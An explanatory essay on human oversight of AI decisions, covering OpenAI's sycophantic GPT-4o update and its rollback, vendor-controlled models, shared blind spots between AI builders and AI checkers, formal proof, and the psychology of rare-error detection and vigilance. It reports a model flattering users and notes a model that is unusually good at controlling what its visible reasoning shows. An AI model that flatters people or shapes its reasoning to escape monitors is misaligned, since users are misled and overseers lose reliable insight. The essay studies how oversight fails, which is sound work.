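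The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because a few experienced people felt uneasy. It chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". Neither account names the person or committee that made the decision, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone was in the position that the tracing condition requires.

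Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That seems right for this launch, but it is harder to turn into a rule, because OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that happened often, a company that stopped a launch whenever testers had a vague doubt would reject many good updates.

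After the release, staff spent two days watching early usage and user feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. In May 2025 the company was studying emotional reliance but did not test for it before release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a new set of evaluations for emotional reliance, which accompanied an update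 on 3 October.

Later models were less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's advances, and the commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the figures. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The same commentary raises the concern that training against one visible fault can leave a subtler form of it, which is close to what happened in Google's training run. The scores also don't show whether OpenAI has since held back an update because its testers had doubts.

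A new test also covers only the fault that prompted it. As Cheng points out, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro before anyone had built a benchmark for how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. A later benchmark showed that the model was exceptionally good at this. Developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning would have wanted to know that before the release.

The best argument for accepting imperfect tests is that OpenAI could undo its mistake. It restored a working earlier version within days, although this did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. The rollback worked because people could see the fault in ordinary conversations and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users to notice it.

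A rollback would be harder for the agency. Suppose an update raises its errors from 10 a month to 50, and the first successful appeals take three months to arrive. By then, an extra 120 people will have received a wrong decision. The agency could restore the old model in an afternoon, but it would also have to find those claims and decide them again, and some of the people wrongly refused may have lost their homes by then. A rollback also depends on somebody noticing the fault, so the monitoring half of the standard has to provide this remedy.

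### Models that somebody else designed

OpenAI at least had access to the rewards, the tests and the old version. Most organisations that use a large language model have none of these, and the vendor may change the model after they adopt it.

OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, for example, because it expected it to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed. An office whose staff used ChatGPT for drafting that week was using a model that behaved differently, with no notice of the change. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, which helps customers prepare but gives them no say in the updates.

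Vendors also design for a wide range of customers. OpenAI said that no single default could suit everyone who used ChatGPT. If the legislature creates a new benefit for people who care for a relative, the agency's purchased model will start receiving letters about night-time care and shared custody, topics the vendor may never have tested it on. The model will still produce answers, and they may look as confident as its answers to familiar letters. Neither the agency, which knows about the new law, nor the vendor, which knows about the model, is well placed to predict the errors.

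The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) helps to locate the gap. It divides oversight into at least three layers, which the paper illustrates with hospital software. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a system designer watches for drift, a gradual change in the model's performance, and eventually retrains the model. In the compliance layer, an officer uses patients' reports to demand retraining.

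If the hospital bought its software, usually only the vendor can retrain it. A clinical safety officer could watch the error rate rise for months and have no options except to complain or stop using the tool. If the hospital held her responsible for the drift, it would create what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

Buying the same model can also weaken the checks between organisations. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that organisations that license the same model can share blind spots even if they have separate staff, managers and budgets. If the benefits agency and the tribunal that hears its appeals both use the same model to summarise medical letters, a claimant could lose twice because of the same misreading, even though the tribunal's review was formally independent.

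Customers still have some control through the instructions they write. Baum and colleagues, whose method is a written agenda for AI agents, compare this with ordinary delegation. A manager can ask a new caseworker whether she sees why a rule matters, and can rely on professional training and office habits to fill the gaps. An AI agent lacks this training and these habits, and there is no guarantee that talking to it will correct its underlying tendencies, so the customer has to write down what a colleague would have picked up. The customer might leave out an important rule, or state it in a form that the system does not apply as intended. The agent might depart from the rule, or the official who reads the logs might miss the departure. A customer can do a lot to avoid leaving out rules and missing departures, but much less about an agent's tendency to depart from its rules, which depends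 on the vendor's training.

A careful agency can narrow the gap further. It could keep several hundred old claims whose correct answers are known and test the model on them after every update. Its contract could require the vendor to give notice of changes, let the agency stay on an older version for some months, and respond when the agency reports a pattern of errors. The agency could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, so that the model changes only when its staff change it. These measures give the agency a veto over the model it uses. They don't let a small customer redesign a model that a vendor sells to thousands of others, and testing on old claims won't show how the model handles the new carers' benefit.

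### When AI does the design work

Even the vendor's staff now do less of the design themselves. Models write code, look for weaknesses in it and generate tests for it, and the leading AI companies use them to build the next models. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. But Google had reported in October that humans remained involved in its AI research and development, although some components were becoming automated, and that it had found no significant acceleration of the process as a whole.

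Human control over design can weaken even while a person still approves the work. Consider an engineer whose job was to write the program that removes bad examples from a model's training data. Now she describes what she wants, a model writes the program, and she reads the result and accepts or rejects it. She is monitoring a mostly reliable system, like the official who watches the benefits model, and people tend to check such systems less carefully over time. If she approves a faulty filter, the fault enters the design. The design half of the standard then depends on how well she monitors.

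The obvious remedy is to have another model check the first one's work, but two models may miss the same faults. Ghanem sets this out with a formula from older research on software reliability. For each task *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the builder introduces a flaw, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the checker misses that flaw if it is there. Averaged over all tasks, the probability that a flaw gets past both is

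P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

Here E is the average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when tasks that are hard for the builder are also hard for the checker. Multiplying the two failure rates leaves out the covariance.

Suppose one model builds 1,000 program modules and another checks them. The builder puts a flaw in 40 of the 100 difficult modules and none in the rest. The checker misses 5% of flaws in easy modules and 55% in difficult ones, which averages to 10% when engineers plant flaws at random. From that average, the engineers expect about four of the builder's 40 flaws to get through, but 22 do, because all 40 are in difficult modules. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted ones. Here the ratio is 5.5, and it would be 1 if the two models failed independently.

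There is some evidence that models share faults. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which made broadly the same coding errors. Another cited study found that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities rise. The nine models are older than today's, so their flaw rates are weak evidence about current ones, but a lower rate would not make the remaining flaws independent. Ghanem's full hypothesis is that models building, defending and testing the same software fail together, which nobody has yet measured.

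Human reviewers don't automatically solve this. In a well-known experiment, 27 programs written independently by people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict before forming her own view is also somewhat less independent. And automated checkers can be very good. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. An AI company would do better to measure which combinations of checkers miss different things than to put people back into every review on the assumption that they catch more. The combinations it measures should include people who judge the work before they see the model's verdict.

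### What proofs can take over

Designers can guard against some faults without depending on anyone's attention. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It checks the last line as strictly as the first, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

Automated systems can already produce far more than a person can read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's model, worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of computer-checked proof. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 26,000 hours to read them, about 13 years of full-time work. But someone who accepts the proof assistant and the definitions needs to check only that the final statement, which fits on one line, is the theorem.

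Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the method to working software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which used to take experts years. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs instead cover every input up to a set size. They ran to about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report by the Russian technology news site OpenNET. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

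Formal proof is a strong reply to the problem of shared blind spots. Even if the same model writes the code and the proof, a false belief about the code makes the proof fail. Ghanem accepts that formal proof restores independence for the kinds of fault it covers.

A proof guarantees only the statement that people chose to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a proof that programs will not crash or misuse memory, limited to 239 points of entry into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. A benefits program that refused every paper claim without crashing could pass the same proof. Checking a program against its specification, the written statement of what it should do, does not reveal errors in the specification itself. Ghanem therefore leaves people with authority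 over the specification, accountability for the result, and the power to halt the system as a last resort.

Most of what the agency cares about is hard to specify in this way. It could move some rules out of the trained model into ordinary code and have a model prove that the code never issues a refusal when a document is missing or when the claim is for disability benefit. It could not do this for the rule that claimants must be in hardship, because nobody has a formal definition of hardship. Decisions about hardship would stay with the trained model, and the agency would still need someone to find the model's errors.

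## Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose the agency gives that job to an official who is well trained, alert and able to hold any payment or refusal. Each month she has to find ten wrong decisions among 10,000. She may still catch almost none of them, because the rarity of the errors changes which decisions it makes sense for her to flag.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists analyse this kind of task with signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

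When the official reviews a decision, flagging a wrong one is a hit, passing a wrong one is a miss, and flagging a correct one is a false alarm. Her hit rate is the share of wrong decisions she flags, and her false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions she flags. The agency needs to know both. A test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion" (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026), since an official who flagged all 10,000 claims would have a perfect hit rate.

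Her hit rate and false-alarm rate both depend on her sensitivity and her criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is how well she can tell wrong decisions from correct ones. The criterion is how much evidence of error she needs before she flags a decision. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling hit rate alone does not show which has changed. She gets fewer hits and more false alarms if her sensitivity drops, but fewer of both if she starts to need more evidence.

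The simplest version of the theory reduces everything she notices about a claim to one number, the strength of the evidence that the decision is wrong. For correct decisions this number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrong decisions the distribution has the same spread but its mean is d′. She flags every decision whose number exceeds her criterion, *x*. If Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, then:

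Hit rate = 1 − Φ(x − d′)

False alarm rate = 1 − Φ(x)

If d′ is 2, a typical wrong decision looks more suspicious than about 98% of correct ones. If she sets *x* at 1, she catches about 8 of the 10 errors and raises about 1,585 false alarms. Only one flag in 190 is right, and at five minutes a flag the checks take 133 hours a month. If she sets *x* at 3, she raises only about 13 false alarms but catches just 1 or 2 errors, even though her ability to tell wrong decisions from correct ones is the same.

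The agency can estimate d′ from her record by converting her hit rate and false alarm rate to positions on the normal curve and subtracting the second from the first. A hit rate of 84% lies at 1 and a false alarm rate of 16% at −1, so d′ is 2. With ten errors a month, she will sometimes catch none, and the formula then gives an infinite result. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction that adds a half to each count, and recommends pooling results from several tests.

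### Where she should set the criterion

The official should flag a decision when passing it would do more expected harm than flagging it. Before she looks at a claim, the odds that the model decided it correctly are (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the base rate, the share of decisions that are wrong. Here they are 999 to 1. Evidence of strength *x* is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a correct one. Flagging is worthwhile once that ratio exceeds

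β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Taking logarithms and solving for *x* gives the best criterion:

x∗ = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, β is 999 and the best criterion is about 4.45. Her hit rate is then about 0.7%. She catches one error every 14 months or so and raises a false alarm about every two years. The result changes a great deal when a miss costs more:

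| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Errors caught, of 10 a month | False alarms a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 3.30 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 100 | 2.15 | 4.4 | 157 |
| 999 | 1.00 | 8.4 | 1,585 |

In the last row, the weight given to a miss exactly offsets the rarity of errors. If a false alarm leads only to a five-minute check, that row is right for an agency willing to spend 83 hours of staff time to avoid missing one wrong decision. That doesn't seem excessive for a refusal that could make someone lose their home. But a false alarm may do more harm than five minutes of lost staff time if it delays a payment that somebody needs.

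A monitor who almost never intervenes may be responding correctly to the penalties her employer has set. Suppose her manager gives her one black mark for each payment she holds needlessly and one for each error she misses. When errors are rare, she gets the fewest marks by holding almost nothing. If she holds only one payment in a year, her manager may think she has stopped paying attention, even though she is doing what the penalties encourage. In practice, the incentives may discourage holding payments even more, because a claimant whose payment is late complains at once, while the manager may never hear about one who gives up after a wrongful refusal.

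Urging her to try harder doesn't change how rare errors are or how much misses and false alarms matter. Better evidence would help more. If the agency showed her the original payslips next to the model's summary and this raised d′ from 2 to 4, she would catch about 6 errors a month with one false alarm, even if misses and false alarms mattered equally. The figures for strict criteria depend on the far tail of the normal curve, which real evidence may not follow, so they indicate only the direction and rough size of the effect.

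*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) separates role responsibility, the duties someone holds, from causal responsibility, how much that person's actions affect the outcome. An operator may have full authority to override a system and still barely change the probability of each outcome. With equal costs and a d′ of 2, the official reduces the agency's wrong decisions from 10 a month to 9.93. Douer and Meyer therefore call broad policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading, and propose measuring the person's contribution instead. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same equal-variance model to predict that contribution for people working with a classifier.

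### Experiments with rare targets

The formula describes what an ideal monitor would do. Experiments show that real people also become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, and so miss a larger share of them. Researchers call this the prevalence effect.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes an early experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969). Participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were more common, participants scored more hits and more false alarms, as expected if they had relaxed their criterion for reporting one.

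The disks appeared and disappeared whether or not anyone was paying attention. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) avoided this problem by letting people look at each image for as long as they wanted. Their participants, who were not professional screeners, searched for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the same effect in searches for skin lesions and driving hazards, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

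In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists at work by adding 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. The additions raised the share of cancers in their workload only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study.

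The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. False alarms rose from 20% of healthy cases in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, but that difference was not statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because laboratory readings had no consequences for patients. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. An experiment that varied only prevalence would be impractical, because radiologists would notice if half of their real patients had cancer. The study has only 50 cancers, but it is still better evidence about professional monitors than experiments with students looking for tools, however large. Wolfe (2016),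 in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, suggests that low prevalence might account for perhaps half of the errors in breast screening, and reports similar effects among newly trained airport screeners and cytologists reading cervical tests.

The clinic results also suggest that people adjust to rarity less than the formula recommends, or that they consider a miss far worse than a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.3%, the radiologists' hit and false alarm rates would be optimal if a missed cancer were about 270 times as bad as a false alarm. If the radiologists adjusted less than the formula recommends, doing so would have saved some patients in this case.

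None of these studies tested a base rate as low as the agency's 0.1%. The nearest evidence comes from a game in which players screened images for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. These frequencies are for each kind of item, so players could have seen illegal items quite often while hardly ever seeing a particular kind. The agency's official may face both problems, since errors are rare overall and each kind may be rarer still. If her ten monthly errors are of five different kinds, she will see each kind about twice in 10,000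 claims.

### A stricter criterion or a shorter search

An official might miss a wrongful refusal because she notices an odd income figure but decides it is not odd enough to flag, or because she closes the file before reaching the page with the figure. The dual-threshold model, the leading explanation of the prevalence effect, allows for both. It combines a threshold for identifying something as a target (the criterion) with a threshold for giving up the search.

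The evidence for a stricter criterion is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with 1–30% targets and one with 40–60%. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity did not reliably change, and professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had 2–5% targets, and few had less than 1%.

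Feedback made the shift larger. Participants who were told after every answer whether they were right mostly learned that there had been no target, which probably taught them to expect none. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead widen their idea of what counts as a target. An official who gets no feedback might begin to flag claims that she would have passed a month earlier. This widening has not appeared reliably in visual search, but Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the prevalence effect in jobs where people rarely learn the outcome.

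*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking studies in which people also searched less as targets became rarer. They looked at fewer objects in each image and decided more quickly that there was no target. An official who searches a long file this way will not see some of the evidence, even if she would have judged it well.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people sometimes miss a target because they see it but have already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to find tools among other objects and let half correct their previous answer. Without corrections, participants missed 10% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. With corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the remaining differences were not statistically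 significant. Participants also answered faster in the searches just before a miss than in those just before a hit.

Fleck and Mitroff thought the effect might therefore matter little in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and has time to think. But later results from the breast clinic showed that experienced radiologists missed 30% of cancers, and hasty key presses are unlikely to explain why. They probably do explain some misses in fast tasks such as baggage screening, and an undo button is a simple precaution at the agency too.

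It is less certain how much early quitting contributes. In one set of experiments, forcing people to slow down did little to reduce misses, although Fleck and Mitroff suggest that participants may have just started their search later. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the early-quitting explanation. The prevalence effect seems to come from both a stricter criterion and early quitting, but the stricter criterion is much better established, and early quitting depends on the task. There is more room for early quitting when an official has to read a 40-page file than when they see one short summary per claim.

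### Hidden errors, clusters and unknown base rates

The calculation gave every wrong decision the same average strength of evidence, but in practice some errors leave no trace in what the monitor sees. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful error detection depends on whether people can detect the errors at all, as well as on the overseer's ability and the interventions available. If the model misreads a medical letter and the official sees only its summary, the refusal may look just like a correct one. For that error d′ is 0, and she will flag it no more often than a correct decision. If four of the ten monthly errors are like this, an official using a criterion of 1 will catch fewer than six errors instead of eight, with the same 1,585 or so false alarms. Unfairness can also be impossible to see in a single file, as it was with the health-care algorithm.

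Errors may also cluster. Suppose a faulty update produces all 120 of the year's errors in one day of 500 claims. The annual base rate is still 0.1%, but on that day it is 24%. If missed errors and false alarms were equally bad, an official who knew this would lower her criterion to about 1.6 and catch about 80 of the errors. If she kept the criterion of 4.45 that suits the annual average, she would probably catch one at most. Douer and Meyer's model has the same weakness, since it assumes that the system's behaviour is stable over time and that everyone's abilities are known. Clusters can make detection easier, though, if someone watches totals as well as single claims. An official who would not have questioned any single refusal of a paper claim can see a sudden jump in the number of such refusals.

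Finally, she may have no way of knowing the base rate, because she sees only the errors she catches and any that claimants later overturn on appeal. Wolfe points out that radiologists have the same difficulty, since a patient whose cancer they missed may never return to the clinic. Unless the agency audits a random sample of claims or plants known errors among them, it cannot easily tell whether she catches few errors because the model is good or because she is inattentive. If the model's errors rose from 10 a month to 50, an official with a criterion of 4.45 would still catch none of them in about 70% of months, compared with 93% before.

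## How attention declines over a watch

The calculations for the benefits agency left out any decline in the official's attention over the day. In experiments, people who watch for rare signals usually start to miss more of them within the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. They have reproduced it many times since the 1940s but still disagree about what changes in the person. Most of their evidence comes from tasks much simpler than checking a benefit claim.

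### The clock test

On long flights over the Bay of Biscay during the Second World War, British aircrew watched radar screens for blips that revealed German submarines. They had extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth carried out.

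*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the test that Mackworth reported in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface like a clock hand, covering the same distance every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. About one movement in 100 was therefore a signal, ten times the error rate at the agency.

Participants missed more skips after the first half hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10%, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. People who took a half-hour break after their first half hour recovered completely. In many later experiments, the whole decline took only 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. If the official followed that pattern, she would work almost all of a seven-hour day at the lower detection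 rate unless she took breaks.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert during the watch. In one two-hour condition, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Detection then rose sharply, although waiting for the call had lowered their performance overall. In another condition, a second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told participants beforehand to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

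In Klein and Feltmate's summary of the results, an interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. However, the telephone message was itself an exhortation, so its effect may have come from the encouragement, the interruption or both. It is safer to conclude that a warning given beforehand, such as a manager telling the official on Monday to stay alert all week, does little.

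People differ widely from these averages. *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* (1961), a US Army research plan, cites a study in which 20 to 50% of participants showed no decline. People's scores on visual tasks were also very stable over four weeks, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.91, so the Army hoped to select good monitors by testing them. But people who did well on one vigilance task did not necessarily do well on another.

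### Lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion or lapses

Early researchers mostly counted missed signals and treated false alarms as guesses. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent drew attention to studies in which false alarms had fallen along with detections. That pattern suggested that observers had adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal rather than become less sensitive to signals.

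Broadbent and Margaret Gregory tested this in two papers that Klein and Feltmate describe in their history of the field. In the 1965 experiments, a light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and the signal was an occasional, slightly brighter flash. After each flash, participants said whether it was a signal and whether they were sure. Their sensitivity (d′) did not fall during the watch, but they became more reluctant to report signals they were unsure about. Broadbent and Gregory had reached the same conclusion in their 1963 paper, although that study found no vigilance decrement (a decline in detections over the watch).

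Also in 1963, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported the opposite, that sensitivity fell as the watch went on. Their participants watched a smoothly moving clock hand for brief pauses. Sensitivity fell even when participants knew how the pauses were distributed. It also fell in forced-choice tests, where reluctance to report a signal cannot lower the score because participants must pick one of the options.

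Parasuraman's analysis in the late 1970s suggested that both results could be right for different tasks. He concluded that sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. To test this, he played participants 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three blocks of 15 minutes. Some listened for a tone they could hear directly within a burst of noise. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than the rest, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, but sensitivity fell only in the group that had to remember the usual loudness at the faster rate.

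See and colleagues (1995) then pooled 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them. The mean effect was 0.71, measured as the fall between the first and last periods of the watch relative to the ordinary variation in scores. The results did not fully fit Parasuraman's rule. Slow tasks in which people could compare the stimuli directly had an average effect of 0.91 when the signal was a physical change such as brightness, though only seven conditions were of this kind. See and colleagues concluded that people lose sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks than researchers had thought.

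Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that many modern tasks are so short or easy that participants make almost no false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that because false alarms cannot fall below zero, a stricter criterion then lowers only the hit rate, which looks like lost sensitivity.

Suppose the official's true d′ stays at 3 while her criterion rises from 2.5 to 3 between the first hour and the second. Her hit rate drops from 69% to 50%, and her false alarm rate drops from 0.6% to 0.1%. If she reviews only 50 correct decisions in each hour, she will probably raise no false alarms in either. An analyst would then estimate the same false alarm rate for both hours and conclude that d′ had fallen by 0.5, although only her criterion had changed.

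Thomson and colleagues also had participants read words and report any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. The second group also saw a few lures, which named creatures without four legs. When the researchers analyzed all the responses, sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups. When they compared only targets with lures, which people confused often enough to measure, they found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity.

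Fraulini and colleagues replied that this argument had theoretical, methodological and procedural problems. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature, and consider it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss for every vigilance task. Thomson and colleagues' argument still weakens the 1995 average, because it applies to any of the 138 conditions in which false alarms were close to zero. It applies less to Mackworth and Taylor's results, since most of their conditions produced many false alarms.

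Lapses in attention are another explanation, which Jerison and Pickett raised in 1963. While a person is looking away or thinking about something else, she makes neither hits nor false alarms. Suppose the official catches 84% of errors and flags 16% of correct decisions when she is attending, which gives a d′ of 2. If her mind is elsewhere for a quarter of the claims, her overall rates fall to 63% and 12%. The usual formula would then give a d′ of 1.5 and a slightly stricter criterion, although neither changed while she was paying attention. Lapses could even explain the forced-choice result, since people who are not attending have to guess.

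Researchers can separate these possibilities better if they vary how obvious the signals are. Someone with a stricter criterion misses more of the faint signals but still reports the obvious ones, while someone who has stopped looking misses both. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that one analysis of this kind found evidence for all three changes (lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses), but later studies with the same method found reliable evidence only for the last two. One large dataset had appeared to show lower sensitivity, but analysis with the new method pointed to lapses instead.

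A stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported part of the explanation. Lapses probably account for much of what researchers once took for lost sensitivity, though sensitivity may still decline somewhat in fast tasks that strain memory.

The agency would need to know which change was affecting its official, because the remedies differ:

| What has changed | Correct decisions she flags | Obvious errors | What might help |
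|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sensitivity | As many or more | She catches most | Clearer evidence, a slower pace, the rule shown beside the claim |
| Stricter criterion | Fewer | She catches most | Accurate figures on the model's errors, less blame for needless holds |
| Lapses | Fewer | She misses some | Breaks, shorter shifts, decisions that wait until she has read the file |

If the agency mistook her lapses in attention for a strict criterion, it might tell her to flag any claim she slightly doubted. She would raise more false alarms when paying attention and still miss the errors in files she had barely looked at.

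### Why the decline happens

Diagnosing that a monitor has become stricter or stopped attending does not explain why. One group of theories holds that watching is hard work and uses up mental resources that people cannot quickly restore. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which more demanding tasks produced larger declines, and the effect seems worse in people who have lost sleep. But the effect of Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain this way. His participants had been watching for an hour without rest, yet a single message sharply raised their performance. Researchers have also struggled to say what the resources are. Some have proposed the brain's supply of glucose and glycogen, but nobody has shown that depleting it causes the decline.

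Other theories attribute the decline to boredom. When little happens, people's minds wander, and in several studies they reported more mind-wandering as the task went on. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a study by Casner and Schooler of pilots flying approaches in a simulator. When the pilots had more automation and nothing to do, they thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead. However, boredom does not easily explain why making a task harder can make the decline worse, since a harder task should leave less room for other thoughts. One experiment found a decline under both low and high mental load but none at an intermediate level. That result would reconcile the two groups of theories, but other researchers have not always reproduced it.

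Ariga and Lleras (2011) suggested that people stop keeping a goal in mind when they pursue it without interruption. They found that brief, rare breaks from a task could prevent the decline in attention, and they attributed this benefit to people setting the goal aside and taking it up again. In a later pair of experiments, people who rested completely did best when they returned to the task, while the benefit of switching tasks depended on the other task. This suggests that setting the goal aside is not the whole explanation, because switching to any other task should then work about as well as resting.

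Detection may also decline because people learn that signals are rarer than they expected. On this account, they report too many at first, then adjust until they report about as many signals as there are. One analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this idea. But a half-hour rest restored detection in the clock test, even though resting gives people no reason to think signals are common. If the idea were right, Mackworth's warning to expect more signals should also have helped, but it had no effect.

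Learning of this kind could nonetheless matter a lot at the agency, and some of it would be justified. Suppose the official starts the job expecting one wrong decision in 100 and gradually learns that the rate is one in 1,000. If her d′ is 2, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, her best criterion rises from 3.30 to 4.45. Her hit rate then falls from about 10% to 0.7%. A rest would not undo that change, because her new estimate is correct.

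Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that depend on the situation. That seems right, because no theory explains all the findings. An employer therefore cannot rely on a single theory when designing the job. Making the work more demanding might relieve boredom in one monitor and exhaust another.

### How far this applies to monitoring AI

The official probably has an advantage over participants in the clock test, because a wrongful refusal stays in the file until somebody reads it, while a participant who is daydreaming during a skip has missed it for good. By 1971 Broadbent had concluded that detections do not decline when signals persist. Hemmerich and colleagues write that people also do better on vigilance tasks when they control the pace, and cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall with time. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe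 a task in which performance drops within three minutes, but few people who review AI output do anything like it. Images follow one another without a pause, and participants have to notice when one stays for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8.

The official's task could be much closer to that of Mackworth's participants if the agency had her watch decisions scroll past on a dashboard and take effect at once. An error would then leave the screen within seconds. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as gathering evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in, and they list system logs as one source. A log lets her go back to something she missed, but the hold button is useful only if she does so before the payment is sent.

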